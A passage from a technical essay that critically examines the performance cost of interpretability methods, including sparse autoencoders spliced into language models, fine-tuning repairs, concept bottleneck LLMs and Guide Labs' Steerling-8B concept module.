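A more common measure made the same SAE look nearly perfect. "Loss recovered" compares the spliced model with one whose activations at that layer are all zero:

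loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE)/(loss with zeros − original loss).

The SAE's score of 98.2% is relative to setting the activations to zero, which ruins the predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the original loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a score of 98.2% would mean that splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 0.18, which is more than most of the increases in the table.

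Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models of several sizes and found that the lowest achievable loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.06), where C is the training compute. By that rule, a model with a loss of 2.50 would have had a loss of 2.87 if trained with a tenth of the compute. A rise from 2.50 to 2.60 is equivalent to losing almost half the compute. GPT-4 may follow a somewhat different curve, but the curve for any large model is similarly flat.

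Average loss can also hide a large increase on a few tokens. Suppose 2% of tokens depend on recalling a fact, and the probability of the right token there drops from 0.8 to 0.1. The average loss rises by only 0.04, even though the model now gets most of these facts wrong. An SAE may also damage different predictions from those a less trained model gets wrong, so GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have the same loss as a model trained with 10% of the compute but different abilities.

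Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error with a fixed number of active features.

### Repairing the loss with a little training

Ordinary SAE training treats all errors of the same size alike, but the later layers respond strongly to some errors and hardly at all to others. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, therefore changed the objective for the last 25 million training tokens, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the total. The new objective is

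½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities of the spliced model are from those of the original. The program resets α for every batch so that the two terms have equal weight. Only the SAE's weights change.

This step reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAEs by 20% to 50% in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It usually worked at least as well as using both terms throughout training, and took about half the time. The exception was an SAE with only 20 active features, which was still improving when training stopped.

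Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model to it. They used LoRA, the method that Draye and colleagues applied to OLMo-7B, which replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB and trains only the two thin matrices A and B. They trained these matrices to minimize the divergence from the original model's predictions. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of training removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17. The improvement was greater in larger models. With the SAE in place, the adapted models also did better than the unadapted ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

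Both methods train the spliced model to imitate the original, so the original model serves as the control. Training the original the same way without an SAE wouldn't change its weights, because its divergence from itself is already zero. This comparison therefore avoids the problem of missing controls that complicated earlier ones, and the extra training can't hide a loss in performance.

Combining the two repairs brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen also found that a tiny rank-2 adapter on the SAE itself achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Ordinary SAE training therefore seems to leave one simple error that several methods can correct. At least half of the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE is harder to remove.

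If the model is adapted, the features describe a slightly different network, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to understand the original. Karvonen therefore prefers to change the SAE. Karvonen's fine-tuning improved predictions but did not consistently improve the features. Single features in ReLU SAEs matched known concepts more closely, but removing features became a less effective way to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

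### When many layers change at once

To trace a computation from one layer to the next, we need readable features at several layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark inserted SAEs with 131,072 features, about 50 of them active, at evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The loss was 3.55 with three SAEs, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number. A model that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency would have a loss below 10.

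These increases in loss are much larger than the sum of the increases from single SAEs. Delisle and Tan measured an increase of 0.089 for one layer of the same model, and seven times that is about 0.6. The original model's loss on this text was presumably below 2.45, the loss that Chen, Engels and Tegmark reached with three SAEs after adaptation, so the seven SAEs raised the loss by more than 5. The two experiments used different SAEs and different text, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. A more likely cause is that errors from one SAE change the activations that reach the next, which reconstructs them badly because they are unlike any in its training data.

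Training low-rank adapters with all the SAEs in place reversed much of the increase in loss, reducing it from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. The loss was still 0.33 higher with seven SAEs than with three, and seven is less than a quarter of the model's 32 layers.

Many researchers avoid the loss in predictive performance by adding the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back to the reconstructed activations as a separate term. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but nobody can interpret the error term, and it may contain whatever the features miss.

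Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used both approaches in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained sparse features to imitate the MLP blocks in every layer, then ran the model with the features in their place. In an 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts. To explain the answer to a particular prompt, they added the error terms back, which made the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt.

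### Concept bottlenecks in pretrained language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of concepts, named in advance, to pretrained models. They first applied it to text classification with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. ChatGPT generated 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a separate model scored how closely each text matched each concept. The final classifier used only the concept layer. Its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below to 0.3 points above that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

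That result depends on a correction to the training scores. ChatGPT had proposed each concept for one class, and Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero for every text from a different class. Without this correction, accuracy was 0.9 to 5 points below the ordinary model's. But the correction uses each text's true class, so it leaks class information into the concept labels. For example, a positive restaurant review that mentions high prices gets a score of zero for "overpriced" because that concept belongs to negative reviews. The "overpriced" unit therefore learns partly whether the review is negative.

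One of their own tests is consistent with this. When they removed "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price. The other 21% apparently didn't, although some of those classifications may be wrong.

Sun and colleagues then converted Llama3-8B, a text-generating model. A short list of concepts is not enough to predict the next token, so they added a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer, and the output layer takes both as input. To keep concept information out of the unnamed units, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from those units, while training the units to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible.

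The concepts were each dataset's labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. The table compares the model with a Llama3-8B fine-tuned without a concept layer. To measure steering success, Sun and colleagues turned one concept's unit up and the others off, then checked how often the model wrote about that concept.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, ordinary | Concept accuracy, bottleneck | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, bottleneck | Steering success |
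|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.9% | 96.4% | 84.7 | 116.2 | 82% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.5% | 98.6% | 6.6 | 13.0 | 95% |
| AGnews (news) | 94.9% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 18.3 | 85% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 41.5 | 37.6 | 76% |

Concept accuracy hardly changed. Perplexity, where lower is better, is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so a rise from 6.6 to 13.0 means the loss increased by 0.68 nats. Sun and colleagues still call the perplexities similar, because text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of about 500.

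This perplexity can't be compared with the increase in loss from splicing in an SAE. Each model wrote text without a prompt, and the original Llama3-8B scored how predictable that text was. The test can detect broken sentences, but it doesn't measure how well the converted model predicts text that people wrote. A model that kept repeating simple sentences could get an excellent score. For a comparison with an SAE, we would need the converted model's loss on held-out text. We would also need tests of knowledge and reasoning, which a model can fail while writing fluently.

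We also learn little from the experiment about how much of the model became readable. Two to 14 units have names, and nearly all the information needed to choose the next word must pass through the unnamed ones. The named units do influence the text, since steering with them worked 76% to 95% of the time. When Sun and colleagues left out the adversarial classifier, steering worked 21% to 69% of the time. But that classifier is linear, so the unnamed units could still contain non-linear information about the concepts.

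### Training with a concept layer from the start

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a much larger set of concepts into Steerling-8B before training it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, and splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

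Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, û is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns, and ε is the remainder. An automated pipeline labelled the training text with 33,732 named concepts, and the model has three times as many unnamed ones. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

Because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to h. Inserting the module therefore doesn't have to change any prediction. Any loss in predictive performance comes from the training, which pushes h towards vectors that the concepts can express. For example, Madsen and colleagues randomly removed ε part of the time, so that the model couldn't rely on it.

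### Does the cost grow with compute?

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller diffusion and autoregressive (next-token prediction) models with and without the concept module and fitted curves to their losses. They conclude that the module imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

| Model type | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, with concepts | Fitted minimum loss, ordinary | Fitted minimum loss, with concepts |
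|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

The offset they describe is a change in the exponent, and they don't give the difference in nats at equal compute. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 13% with an exponent of −0.060 and by 15% with −0.070. If we took the curves literally, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

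Madsen and colleagues don't believe that either. The concept module has about the same number of concepts at every scale, so its share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts do unusually badly for their compute, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. The fitted minimum losses are also uncertain. For autoregressive models, the 90% intervals run from 1.52 to 1.93 without concepts and from 0.49 to 1.59 with them.

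The curves are reasonable evidence that the performance penalty didn't grow over the range of compute tested, but that range is narrow. The largest of the main compute budgets is 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for those with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and it has no matching ordinary model trained on the same data.

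Its final loss was 2.72, while the better of two curves fitted to the small models predicted 2.61. Madsen and colleagues present this as a successful prediction, but the small models all had concept modules, so the comparison tests how predictable the loss of such models is and not how much the module raises it.

### Comparison with other models

The table shows average percentage scores on two sets of benchmarks, one for the base models and one for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues took most of the other models' scores from published reports.

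| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base score is about 11% below the average of the other six models, which fits the paper's "within approximately 10%", but 16 points below the best of them. After instruction tuning, its score is 26% below the average of the other five. None of these models is close to the best available in 2026.

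The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could explain much or all of the difference. They also used different data and training methods. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored ten points higher but also used more compute. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses were unrelated to concepts. Madsen and colleagues masked too many tokens late in pretraining, which damaged its MMLU score. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with less masking and better data, raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much the module reduces performance.

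### How much of the prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each logit that comes from concepts:

(|known part| + |unknown part|)/(|known part| + |unknown part| + |remainder|).

Concepts accounted for an average of 87.6% of the logit after the extra training and 89.3% after instruction tuning, leaving 12.4% and 10.7% to the remainder. But these shares include unnamed concepts. If known concepts contribute 2 to a logit, unknown concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 87.5%, even though named concepts contribute only 25%.

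The measure also ignores cancellation. If the known part contributes 5 to a logit, the unknown part −5 and the remainder 1, the known and unknown parts together have a 91% share, even though they cancel and the logit equals the remainder. To know how far the named concepts explain the model's predictions, we would need separate figures for them and a test of the model with everything else removed.

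Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder in smaller models, which necessarily makes the concept share 100%. They kept the remainder because the models without it were noticeably less capable. Those models could still use the unnamed concepts, so a model restricted to the named ones would probably lose more capability.

The named and unnamed parts are also not fully separate. A penalty on linear dependence between them is meant to stop them from carrying the same information, but its value rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, so the overlap grew.

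### Could a finished model get such a module?

Because of the remainder ε, we could attach a concept module to a trained model such as Llama without changing its predictions. But it is difficult to make the model rely on the concepts instead of ε without making its predictions worse.

We can't infer from Steerling-8B how much training that would take, because its concept share rose from 62% to 85% during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, while the model was also learning language. A finished model might need far less training because it already represents many of the concepts. But a brief fine-tune might not be enough, because nothing in the model's original training favored representing them along separate directions.

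Madsen and colleagues found that, after pretraining, about a third of the less common concepts failed to respond when they tried to steer the model with them. They then ran the same 10-billion-token training twice, with and without short phases that taught the model to respond to steering. The phases improved steering and hardly changed results on five benchmarks. For example, MMLU rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.1% to 41.5%.

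This comparison has a proper control, and it shows that later training can make concepts more useful with little loss of predictive performance. But the model already had its concept module before that training. A direct test would add the module to an ordinary trained model, train this model and a copy without the module further in the same way, and compare their losses on held-out text as ε shrinks.
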